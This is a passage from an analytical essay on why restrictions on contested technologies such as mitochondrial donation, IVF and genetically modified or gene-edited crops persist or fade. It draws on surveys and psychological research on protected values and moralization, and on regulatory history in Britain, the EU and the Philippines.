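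For these women, Herbert and her colleagues at Newcastle developed pronuclear transfer. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's fertilised egg with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child gets nearly all its genes from the parents but about 0.1% of its DNA from the donor. In an alternative method, spindle transfer, embryologists make the exchange before fertilisation. *Relatively (im) material* notes that the difference matters morally, since spindle transfer discards an egg and pronuclear transfer discards a day-old embryo.

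A girl born through mitochondrial donation will pass the donor's mitochondria to her children, so the technique changes the germline even though nobody edits a gene.

### Britain's route to permission

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British fertility clinics, gave the Newcastle group a research licence in 2005. An Act of 2008 kept the ban on treatment but allowed Parliament to lift it by approving regulations, without a new Act. The HFEA then convened a scientific panel that reviewed the technique in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the technique was unsafe but asked for more experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reviewed the ethics, and the HFEA held workshops and surveys, which found general support. But when the government consulted on draft regulations in 2014, most of the people who chose to respond were opposed.

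In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the mitochondrial donation regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Research into Policy*, count 17 years of debate leading to this point. The two largest churches in England had objected for different reasons. The Church of England wanted more research before the law changed, a condition scientists could meet. The Catholic bishops objected to destroying embryos, and safety research could not address that objection.

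Clinics still needed a licence before they could start. The HFEA waited for a fourth scientific review in 2016, licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017 and required a committee to approve each patient. Members of Parliament could therefore vote for the technique without judging who should receive it, and the HFEA could stop treatment without another vote if a problem emerged later.

### The births reported in 2025

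The Newcastle team published nothing on the outcomes for eight years. In July 2025 it reported in two papers that seven of the 22 women treated had given birth to eight children. All eight children were developing normally, and none had signs of mitochondrial disease. According to Eastern Eye's *Babies born free of mitochondrial disease using DNA from 3 people*, tests found no faulty mitochondria in five children and levels between 5% and 20% in the other three. Disease typically appears above about 80%. One child had epilepsy that went away by itself and another needed treatment for a heart rhythm problem, but the doctors did not link either condition to the technique.

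Mitochondrial donation transfers a few of the mother's mitochondria along with her nuclear DNA, and their share may grow as the embryo develops. MIT Technology Review's *The idea of using a “three-parent baby” technique for infertility* (2023) describes two babies in whom this seems to have happened. Their parents had used the technique for infertility and carried no disease mutations, so the children were not in danger, but a child of a woman with harmful mutations might be. One of the Newcastle papers, Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues' *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (2025), refers in its title only to reducing risk, whereas earlier advocates had spoken of preventing transmission.

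A commentary in the Hindustan Times' *First results of UK’s three-parent baby technique reveal success* compares the eight babies born with a prediction of 150 a year, and discusses whether eight are enough to show that the technique works. Data from eight young children can rule out a very high rate of early illness, but not a moderate one or an effect that appears in adulthood. In 2026 Bert Smeets, who studies mitochondrial diseases at Maastricht University, warned that the public may wrongly think the procedure is completely safe, according to UA.News' *New data from the UK raise questions about MRT risks*, which summarises a STAT News report.

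American officials had access to the same studies as the British. In 2016 a panel of the US National Academies concluded that trials of mitochondrial donation could be ethical if doctors at first transferred only male embryos, since males do not pass on their mitochondria. But the congressional rider against heritable changes also blocks these trials, and the British births have not changed American law. The first baby born after spindle transfer was a boy whose two siblings had died of Leigh syndrome. A New York doctor performed the procedure in Mexico.

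### What weakened the objections

The birth of healthy children helps explain why the objections faded, probably most of all the objection about birth defects, but it explains less about when they faded. Gallup found majority support for IVF when the world's only test-tube baby was less than two weeks old. Parliament voted for mitochondrial donation before anyone in Britain had been born from it, relying on experiments in animals and donated embryos and on the long record of ordinary IVF.

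The polls give stronger evidence that people respond to who benefits. In the Harris survey, 85% of women thought IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 22% would offer it to single women who could not have children and 11% to lesbians or homosexuals. The laboratory procedure and its risk to an embryo would be much the same in each case. Only 52% of women approved of the procedure itself. Many seem to have judged IVF mainly as help for a childless couple, though some may have disapproved of it without wanting to stop others using it.

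Advocates can encourage this response by redescribing a disputed act as a case of something people already accept. They described IVF as a treatment for infertility rather than the manufacture of life in a laboratory. In Britain, they called another technique "mitochondrial donation", which suggested organ or blood donation, while newspapers wrote about "three-parent babies". The Department of Health acknowledged in 2014 that the technique changes the germline, but it adopted a working definition of genetic modification that covered only nuclear DNA. Members of Parliament could then approve the technique and still say they opposed genetically modified children.

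A new description can be a fair reply to the old objection, even if it doesn't refute it. IVF does treat infertility, and someone who had pictured a baby factory was mistaken about what Steptoe was doing. The British definition is harder to defend, because the reason for protecting descendants from genetic changes applies to any inherited DNA. It would have been more candid to say that the change was small and worth making.

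A regulator that approves individual cases seems to have mattered for mitochondrial donation, which the law would otherwise have forbidden. It let supporters promise a limited exception for families at risk of a specific disease. The contrast with the United States supports this explanation but cannot prove it, because American politics is also more divided over embryos. IVF spread through American clinics without such a regulator, so one is not necessary where treatment is not banned.

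These explanations leave open whether anyone answered the moral objections. Doctors largely answered the fear that IVF would produce damaged children. Later studies found somewhat more birth defects after IVF, partly because of twin pregnancies and the parents' own infertility, but most of the children are healthy. Ramsey's predictions about society held up better, since commercial surrogacy exists and parents now choose embryos by their genes. Many people accept these practices or think the benefits outweigh them, which reflects a change in their values rather than evidence that he was wrong about the consequences. The British Parliament outvoted those who objected to destroying embryos, and Alabama's legislators worked around the objection.

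## Why moral convictions resist evidence, and how worries about risk become convictions

One in ten Americans still calls IVF morally wrong, more than forty years after the first IVF birth. Psychologists have studied how convictions like this differ from ordinary opinions. In some experiments, they offer people a benefit for giving up something they value and observe how they refuse. In others, they track how a preference or a worry about health becomes a moral conviction.

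### Refusing to trade

In five studies for *Protected Values*, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca examined what else goes with a refusal to trade a value at any price. People who refused also tended to be insensitive to quantity, meaning they thought a small violation as bad as a large one. They were angry at the thought of a trade and tended to deny that anyone would ever need to make one. Their own participation mattered to them more than the result. For example, someone who holds forests sacred may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any trees.

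A person who refuses to give up something at any price seems to give it infinite worth, but Iliev and colleagues doubt that this idea is coherent. If a forest were infinitely valuable, its owner should spend everything she has to make a fire slightly less likely, and hardly anyone does that. Her refusal makes sense if she is only following a rule such as "don't destroy forests", which anyone can obey without spending money on fire prevention.

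In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react when someone else proposes a taboo trade-off, the exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one. They asked 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists, to judge ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and nine forbidden ones, including votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.7 for the ordinary purchases and 4.5 for the forbidden ones. The libertarians, only 12 students, hardly minded either kind, so what counts as a taboo depends partly on the community.

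The researchers also asked the students to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Both liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had already read the list of forbidden purchases. Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that merely thinking about such trades makes people feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the list made the students think the proposal had more support.

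### The hospital administrator

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages resources at a hospital. In one version, he can pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the $1 million on other needs such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other, two boys need a transplant and there is only one liver. Tetlock calls this second choice a tragic trade-off because both sides involve a sacred value. The researchers also varied whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought. The table gives the average outrage at Robert, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

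| Robert's decision | Made quickly | Made after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Chooses between two boys (both outcomes) | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Readers judged Robert more harshly for hesitating even when he saved the boy, although the rating of 3.4 was still below the middle of the scale. When he had to choose between two boys, they judged him more favourably if he thought for a long time. Thinking hard about two lives shows respect for both, whereas thinking hard about a life and a sum of money suggests that the life might have a price. Similarly, Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that parents asked what their children are worth in money find the question offensive as well as hard to answer.

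The story did not specify how many other patients the million dollars would help. Some readers may have been angry because they thought the hospital would waste the money on salaries, which is an objection about consequences. But that objection would not explain why they thought less of Robert for hesitating before he saved Johnny.

### Offers that increase opposition

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues extended this research to a real conflict in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person read about a possible peace deal in which their own side gave up something important, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some versions added a material benefit, such as money. In others, the enemy also gave up something it held sacred.

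Among participants who had said that no benefit could ever justify the concession, the material offer increased anger and support for violence, while a sacrifice by the enemy reduced both. The other participants did not react to the material offer this way.

Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found the same reaction in a dispute over a technology in *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (2010). For a minority of Iranians, the country's nuclear energy programme had become a sacred value, and both offers of economic rewards for giving it up and threats of economic punishment made them angrier. Unlike the land in the earlier study, nuclear energy had become sacred only recently.

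*What Sustains Wars* concludes from such research that business-like negotiation would probably fail in intractable conflicts. That may be true of the most committed people, but they are seldom the whole population. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians and found that both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement, with symbolic ones, such as access to holy sites. A material offer can therefore antagonise absolutists and still win over many others.

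### Evidence that the objector has no use for

In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Jonathan Baron came close to asking people what would make them lift a ban. He described practices such as cloning a champion athlete or editing an embryo to raise the child's IQ. In 28% of answers, people said the government should never allow the practice, however great the need. He then asked them to suppose that allowing it would have better consequences than banning it. In 71% of answers they would now allow it, in 9% they could not imagine such a situation, and in 20% they still wanted a ban. When he added that almost everyone in the country wanted the practice allowed, people still favoured a ban in 22% of answers.

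Baron's last question assumed that both requirements of a two-condition restriction had been met, and about a fifth of the answers were still opposed. No study of cloned monkeys or edited embryos could change these consequence-insensitive answers. Most of the other answers depended on consequences, so evidence might have affected them.

Evidence of safety is irrelevant to these objectors because their objection is not based on risk. Presenting the evidence as a reason to give way can also offend them, because doing so implies that their principle was negotiable.

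But safety data probably cause less offence than the experiments might suggest. Ginges and his colleagues offered people a reward for a concession, whereas a report that cloned monkeys are healthy involves no such offer, so an objector is more likely to ignore it than to be angered by it. An estimate of how much money a health service would save by editing embryos is closer to Robert's dilemma, since it sets money against something the objector holds sacred.

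Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people don't weigh drawbacks when a sacred value is at stake. According to the review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, two studies found less activity in certain frontal regions when participants considered fighting and dying for sacred values than for other values. The researchers chose participants for their extreme views, so the result may not hold for ordinary opponents of cloning.

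### Risk estimates that follow the moral judgement

People who think a practice is wrong usually also believe that it does harm. Baron calls this "belief overkill", the tendency to believe that every consideration supports one's own side. In a second experiment, he described people who would benefit from a disputed act, including a single woman who clones herself to have a child. Participants accepted that stopping her would be bad for her in 42% of all answers, but in only 10% of answers from participants with an absolute objection to the act. For a man who clones himself to obtain cells that will protect him from Alzheimer's disease, the figures were 61% and 15%.

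People might oppose cloning because they expect it to harm the woman, so this difference does not prove that the moral judgement came first. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested the direction of influence in *What Dilemma?* (2013). They first confirmed that in real disputes, such as the one over capital punishment, the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it. The association was stronger among people who held their view as a moral conviction and among those who thought they knew a lot about the subject.

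Liu and Ditto then gave people an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently right or that it is inherently wrong. The essays contained no information about its effects, but readers changed their beliefs about its costs and benefits to match the argument. This is good evidence that a moral judgement can alter a factual belief, though it does not rule out influence in the other direction.

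These findings make it harder to tell whether a restriction is based on risk or on taboo. An opponent may sincerely name a risk, see researchers disprove it, and then sincerely name another, because the conviction keeps making new risks seem plausible. Baron thinks this is true of human cloning, and that the practical objections could all disappear without reducing the opposition. He treats this as obvious and does not test it, although Gallup's steady figures on cloning are consistent with it. The same bias tends to make scientists underestimate the dangers of an experiment if they see nothing wrong with it or regard freedom of research as sacred.

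### How firm the refusals are

Many people who say an act is never acceptable have not thought of the cases in which they would accept it. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 63 people whether acts such as causing the extinction of a fish species could ever be acceptable. They then asked some of these people to imagine, for some of the questions, a benefit large enough to justify the act. The share of absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those questions, but stayed almost the same, at 46% and then 47%, on the questions where the same people did not have to imagine a benefit. When people did think of a benefit that would justify the act, they dropped their absolute refusal in 17 cases and still kept it in 16.

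In another of their experiments, 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. In some cases, participants said they would reject the wheat if it did any harm, or even if it did none. Yet they approved it in 43% of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in under 8% when the chance of harm was one in ten. An absolute prohibition should not depend on the odds, so some of these people were exaggerating or had been thinking only of likely and serious harm.

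Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held". Their participants were small groups of mostly young people, who earned a few dollars for answering hypothetical questions online. Asking them to think of exceptions also gave them a clue to what the researcher hoped to hear. The questions covered issues such as dolphins in tuna nets and clothes made by children, and someone whose church has taught for decades that embryos are persons would probably be harder to persuade. But the results are a reason for caution about opinion polls, in which nobody asks a follow-up question. Baron also found that people were more willing to make trade-offs when they imagined themselves as the official solely responsible for the decision than as a citizen answering a survey.

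Later researchers have only partly confirmed the original list of properties. Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin replicated the finding that people with protected values are insensitive to quantity, but when they used a method that drew attention to the overall benefit, these people paid more attention to quantity than others did (Association for Psychological Science, *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making*). *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) found only a weak tendency to disregard the number of harmful acts. People also neglect quantity when nothing sacred is involved (Baron, 1997, *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*), so this neglect is a poor test of a taboo.

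The evidence is also divided on omission bias, the tendency to mind harm more when someone causes it than when someone lets it happen. Early studies found that protected values strengthen this bias, which would help explain why people prefer banning a risky treatment to allowing it, even if more patients die without it. Another paper called *Protected Values*, by Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin, found that such values were associated with a preference for acting over not acting. Its participants felt obliged to protect the environment, as well as forbidden to damage it. Bartels (2008) found that the difference between doing and allowing harm affected people who judged one decision by itself, but not people who compared both options.

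Redescribing a trade-off can also make people accept it. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often acquiesce when a taboo trade-off is presented as a routine or tragic one. Robert could present his decision as a choice between lives by explaining that the million dollars would pay for operations on three other children. This explanation would be deceptive if the money went to salaries instead. Such arguments may not persuade the most committed people, since participants with strong protected values in Tanner and Medin's study gave much the same answers however the outcomes were worded.

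### From a health risk to a moral conviction

Moral convictions that evidence cannot change sometimes begin as worries based on evidence. The psychologist Paul Rozin used the term moralization for the process by which a preference or a worry about risk becomes a conviction about right and wrong, and his main example was smoking in the United States. In the mid-twentieth century, most Americans regarded smoking as a matter of taste. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking causes lung cancer, but a smoker could still reply that he was risking only his own lungs. In 1986 another Surgeon General's report concluded that other people's smoke causes disease in non-smokers. After that, lighting a cigarette near a child was wrong as well as unwise.

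In *The Process of Moralization* (1999), Rozin argued that because of this change, governments are more likely to intervene, people feel entitled to reproach offenders, and parents pass the attitude on to their children more reliably than they pass on a preference. He thought moralization more likely when a habit threatens children or when people associate it with a group they already look down on, an association that has nothing to do with how dangerous the habit is.

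In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (1997), Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess looked for such effects in people who had given up meat for either health or moral reasons. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, avoided more kinds of animal food and gave more reasons for avoiding meat. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they did not like meat any less than the health vegetarians did. Learning that meat was harmless to health would leave a health vegetarian little reason to avoid it, while a moral vegetarian would still have several other reasons, probably including the most important one.

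Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction more directly, by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their basic beliefs about right and wrong. This separates moral conviction from strength of opinion, since someone can care intensely about a football team without thinking its rivals immoral. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported four studies that controlled for the strength of people's opinions. People with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from anyone who disagreed, even the owner of a shop they used. In group discussions they were less cooperative with people who disagreed, and their groups had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling the dispute.

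That last finding is a problem for any restriction that is meant to end when society agrees. Societies usually try to settle moral disagreements through a fair procedure, such as a vote after public consultation, but people with strong moral convictions tend to judge the procedure by its result. In a later survey about physician-assisted suicide, Skitka and her colleagues found that people with stronger moral convictions on the issue trusted the US Supreme Court less to decide it.

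Matthew Feinberg, Chloe Kovacheff and colleagues followed people over time to observe moralization as it happened in *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (2019). The first of their three studies tracked students through a university course that dealt with the suffering of farm animals. In the other two, participants took a short course of disturbing videos compiled by the researchers. The best predictors of who would come to see eating meat as a moral issue were feeling emotions such as disgust and guilt when thinking about it, and connecting it to a principle the person already held, such as that it is wrong to cause needless suffering. The researchers call making this connection moral piggybacking.

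Not everyone moralized the issue, and the researchers describe forces that work against moralization, such as the pleasure of eating meat. The same forces could also give people a reason to stop seeing a practice as a question of right and wrong, as sympathy for childless couples may have done with IVF. However, a student who resists a lecture on animal suffering has not lost a conviction, so the meat studies show more about how convictions form than about how they fade.

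### Moral pressure during the pandemic

Evidence that smoking is harmful grew along with moral disapproval of it, so the two didn't conflict. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, governments adopted drastic measures and people began to moralize them while scientists were still learning about the virus. In *Moralization of Covid-19 Health Response* (2021), Maja Graso, Fan Xuan Chen and Tania Reynolds asked Americans to judge the harms resulting from a policy, including deaths, public shaming and abuse of power by the police. People found the same harms more acceptable when they resulted from efforts to limit the illness than from efforts to protect the economy or reduce traffic deaths.

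The second experiment was in New Zealand, where the government was trying to eliminate the virus from the country. Participants assessed a research proposal that questioned either continuing this strategy or abandoning it. Both versions gave the same amount of information about methods, but people rated the research lower when it questioned continuing. Moral outrage statistically accounted for part of the difference. Some participants may have thought that the strategy was working well and that a study questioning it was less likely to find anything. But if reviewers of real proposals reacted this way, they would hold back research that could show when a restriction was no longer needed.

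Elimination nevertheless ended soon afterwards. In October 2021, when the more contagious Delta variant was spreading in Auckland and most adults had received at least one dose of vaccine, the government announced that it would move away from the strategy. People had attached moral feelings to the policy, but its official purpose was still to prevent illness and death, and ministers could say that vaccines now served that purpose better. People who oppose cloning because they believe it violates human dignity have no comparable substitute for a ban.

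## Genetically modified crops: opposition that outlasted the safety findings

Farmers have grown genetically modified (GM) crops commercially since the mid-1990s, so scientists know far more about the safety of these crops than about the safety of cloning or editing babies. Most GM crops are transgenic, meaning they carry a gene from a species they could not breed with. Some maize has a bacterial gene for a protein that kills caterpillars, and much of the world's soya has one that lets it survive a weedkiller. American farmers adopted both quickly. European governments restricted GM crops, officially because of possible risks, and many kept their restrictions after scientists had looked for those risks and found little. These restrictions should have faded if risk-based restrictions weaken as safety data accumulate.

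### What the safety findings cover

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a US National Academies review of more than 900 publications, found no substantiated evidence that food from the GM crops then on sale was riskier to health than food from conventional crops. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for about 20 years, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little, and found no difference attributable to GM food. The European Commission's *A Decade of EU-Funded GMO Research* (2010) drew on more than 130 projects over 25 years and concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than the products of conventional plant breeding.

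These conclusions apply to tested crops, and a new crop could still contain an unexpected allergen. The American committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. It found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had damaged the environment, but reported that weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a major problem for farmers in many places.

*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, 2016) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 37% of American adults thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The gap between the public and scientists was wider than on climate change or human evolution. In later Pew surveys, the share of Americans who thought GM food worse for their health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018.

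### Opponents who say that no benefit would be enough

Scott and her colleagues suspected that many opponents of genetic modification were not weighing risks. In the summer of 2013 they surveyed 1,022 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed an attention check. Participants said whether they agreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The researchers classed people as absolute opponents if they disagreed with "I do not oppose this" and agreed that the practice should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They set aside 56 people who agreed with both statements.

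Of the remaining 803 people, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering. Of these, 366 were absolute opponents (71% of opponents and 46% of all 803). If they meant what they said, nearly half of Americans opposed genetic engineering regardless of its consequences.

The researchers thought disgust was part of the explanation. They described people eating GM food, such as a woman eating tomatoes with genes added to keep them fresh longer, and measured disgust on a scale from 1 to 9. It averaged 5.5 among absolute opponents, 4.4 among other opponents and 2.6 among supporters. Absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted by things unrelated to genes, which suggests that disgust helps cause the objection. When the researchers asked about fishing that kills dolphins, however, anger, rather than disgust, distinguished the absolute opponents from the others.

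In a pilot study with 355 online participants, some read ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness and hunger among the world's poor, before giving their views. Of these, 29% were absolute opponents, compared with 35% of those who gave their views first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The absolute opponents rated even the best arguments below the middle of the scale.

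There are reasons not to take the 71% literally. By the same method, 72% of participants absolutely opposed fishing that kills dolphins, and Baron and Leshner had found that people often give up such refusals once they think of an exception. The question also covered both plants and animals, so someone who would accept a modified tomato but never a modified cow could truthfully have given the absolute answer, although the researchers interpret that answer as a view about food.

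The pattern was stronger in Europe. For *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and classed 93% of opponents in France and 87% in Germany as consequence-insensitive. In a talk on the same work, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019), they reported that opponents respond specifically to arguments against the moral basis of their opposition, which would fit a taboo.

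### Whether respondents accept the premise

Edward Royzman had found that many people did not believe the assurances in the story of Julie and Mark, and he thinks something similar happened here. He and his colleagues argue in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* that ordinary people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value. People who believe this may not accept the question's premise that the risks are minor and the benefits great. They may agree with the statement about prohibition simply because it is the strongest available way to say that they think the food is dangerous.

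Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) also questioned the role of disgust in *What lies beneath?*. They found that absolute opposition went with a kind of fear, the tendency to feel creeped out by things that are strange or slightly wrong. Once they accounted for this fear, a tendency to feel disgust in the narrow sense, as at rotten food, did not predict absolute opposition. They suggest that the earlier result arose partly because people often say "disgusted" when they mean only that they strongly dislike something. The two groups still disagree about which emotion matters more. If it is fear, evidence might weaken the opposition, since fear concerns what could happen.

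The original data give the critics some support. The perceived risk of GM food predicted support for legal restrictions far better than disgust did. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein's *No Absolutism Here* (2016) reports that, among absolute opponents, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016) replied that these objections were faulty in both theory and statistics. They had already argued that disgust can make people think a food is dangerous. This is plausible, since moral essays changed readers' factual beliefs in Liu and Ditto's experiments. But someone whose disgust has convinced her that GM food is poisonous is still concerned about risk.

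This is a problem for every survey that asks people to imagine a safe product, including the one on AI and jobs, because the people most worried about the danger are the least likely to accept the premise. Researchers could ask respondents afterwards whether they accepted it, or what evidence would change their minds. Without that check, the 71% is best treated as an upper estimate of the share of opponents who object on moral grounds and would not be swayed by evidence.

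Some people may reject the premise that GM food is safe because they are sure they know better. For *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues, including Scott, Inbar and Rozin, asked Americans how well they understood GM food and then gave them true-or-false questions about science and genetics. The most extreme opponents scored lowest but rated their own understanding highest. The researchers found a similar pattern in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. People who think they already understand a subject have little reason to read a safety review or trust a researcher's assumption. But the quiz tested textbook science, and a farmer could fail it and still be right about who controls the price of seed. The study also does not show that learning genetics would have changed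 anyone's mind.

### What European governments gave as their reasons

European opposition had a moral element before most of the restrictions existed. *Europe Ambivalent on Biotechnology* (1997), by the social psychologist George Gaskell and his colleagues, analysed a survey from the autumn of 1996. It found that people would tolerate some risk from a useful application, but that if they had moral doubts about an application, they rejected it regardless of how useful or risky they thought it was. The survey took place before anyone knew how long the restrictions would last.

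From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops for several years, although no law imposed a moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. This was a clear condition that legislators could meet. The EU adopted the rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for sale as food.

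By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the WTO. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay. It also found that bans in six member states were not based on risk assessments, as the agreement on health measures requires. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

The national bans continued after the moratorium ended. European law allowed a government to ban an approved crop under a safeguard clause if it had new evidence of a risk, and eight countries used it to stop farmers from growing particular crops. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, repeatedly found that the evidence did not support the bans. In 2012, for example, it rejected France's case against MON810, an insect-resistant maize. The Commission tried to have some of the bans lifted, but in 2009 a large majority of environment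 ministers voted to let Austria and Hungary keep theirs.

A procedure that admitted only evidence about risk encouraged people to express every objection as a risk, as at the FDA's hearing on cyclamate. EU Directive 2015/412 removed that incentive. It let a member state ban a GM crop from being grown on its territory for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, provided these did not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk. A government could also first ask the company to exclude the country from the approval, and had to give a reason only if the company refused.

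Seventeen countries used the directive by the deadline of October 2015, as did Wallonia in Belgium and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. The companies did not object, so these governments never had to give reasons for their bans. Most European governments evidently wanted to keep the crops out whether or not they could show a risk. The bans therefore count against the claim that risk-based restrictions fade, at least when classified by the reasons governments originally gave.

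The same countries went on importing soya to feed their livestock, most of it genetically modified, so they were not simply enforcing a taboo either. A government that thought genetic modification wrong in itself, or GM crops dangerous to eat, would hardly have allowed this. Giving up the imports would have made meat more expensive, whereas a ban on cultivation cost little because few farmers wanted to grow the crops. The campaign group's article *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* on GMWatch attributes the near absence of GM crops from European fields to opposition from consumers and the market. When supporters lose so little by keeping a restriction, it can last a long time even if their reasons for it are weak.

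### A new legal category

European law has since become more permissive for plants in which breeders have used CRISPR or similar tools to change the plant's own DNA or add genes from plants it could breed with. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules on GM organisms covered the newer methods of altering a plant's own DNA. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which divides the edited plants into two categories.

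Category 1 covers plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must have no more than a set number of changes, some of which are also limited in size. These plants are exempt from the GM rules. Edited plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and approval. So do plants designed to tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that, under the new law, member states may still ban the growing of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

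The regulation took effect on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old rules until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Slovakia and a group led by the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat have both challenged the regulation in court, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September 2026.

The regulation presents the change as a response to evidence, citing a 2021 Commission study that concluded the old requirements could be disproportionate for these plants given what scientists already knew about their safety. But this does not explain why transgenic crops remain under the old rules. They have a much longer safety record than edited plants, and the EU's own research had found no general danger in them. The regulation says only that they "might bear specific risks associated to the transgene" and that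 nothing indicates a need to change their rules.

The new category probably mattered more than the evidence. If a breeder could have produced the same plant by ordinary means, regulators can rely on the safety record of ordinary plants, and politicians can support the plant without defending GM crops. British ministers did something similar when they defined genetic modification to exclude changes to mitochondrial DNA. The European category has a better scientific basis, since biologists can compare an edited plant's mutations with natural ones. It also had a practical justification, since the old rules are hard to enforce when a laboratory often cannot tell an edited plant from one with the same natural mutation.

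A gene from an unrelated species may produce an unfamiliar protein, which is a good reason to test each transgenic crop individually. It does not explain why a country should still refuse to grow a crop that has passed.

England took a similar route. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 created a lighter system for plants and animals whose genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding, and regulations brought it into use for plants in November 2025. *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful*, an article in The Ecologist, reports that the High Court has since found that the government introduced those regulations unlawfully. The lead claimant, Pat Thomas, is a former editor of the magazine. Officials had misinformed the minister about his legal powers, including his power to require labels. Because the error concerned the minister's powers, the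 judgment is not new evidence that the plants are dangerous.

### Golden rice in the Philippines

Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months of losing their sight. Philippine regulators permitted commercial growing in 2021, after regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had assessed the rice favourably as food.

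On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit for genetically modified rice after a challenge by Greenpeace and other opponents. The ruling also covered an insect-resistant aubergine. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* quotes the judges as saying that "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" created potentially severe threats to people and the environment. The court banned commercial growing until the government agencies submitted proof of safety and legal compliance.

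This restriction is based on risk and states the condition for lifting it, but that condition may be very hard to meet. If disagreement among experts is enough to justify the ban, opponents of GM crops can keep it in place by continuing to disagree, however many studies the developers produce. After the ruling, Greenpeace's campaigner said GM crops "have never been proven safe", without specifying what would count as proof.

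By June 2026, Philippine regulators had approved another GM rice, HIZ039, which contains extra iron and zinc and comes from the same two research institutes as golden rice. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, wants cultivation suspended. According to the article, regulators approved HIZ039 even though Supreme Court rulings on golden rice and the aubergine had exposed flaws in the country's biosafety rules. The legal dispute over golden rice therefore did not block all later approvals, but it gave opponents an argument against the next crop.

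### Objections that food-safety data do not answer

Many critics of GM crops object to how farmers use the crops, who profits from them and whether shoppers can avoid them. These critics are not mainly worried about poisoning and have no taboo against moving genes.

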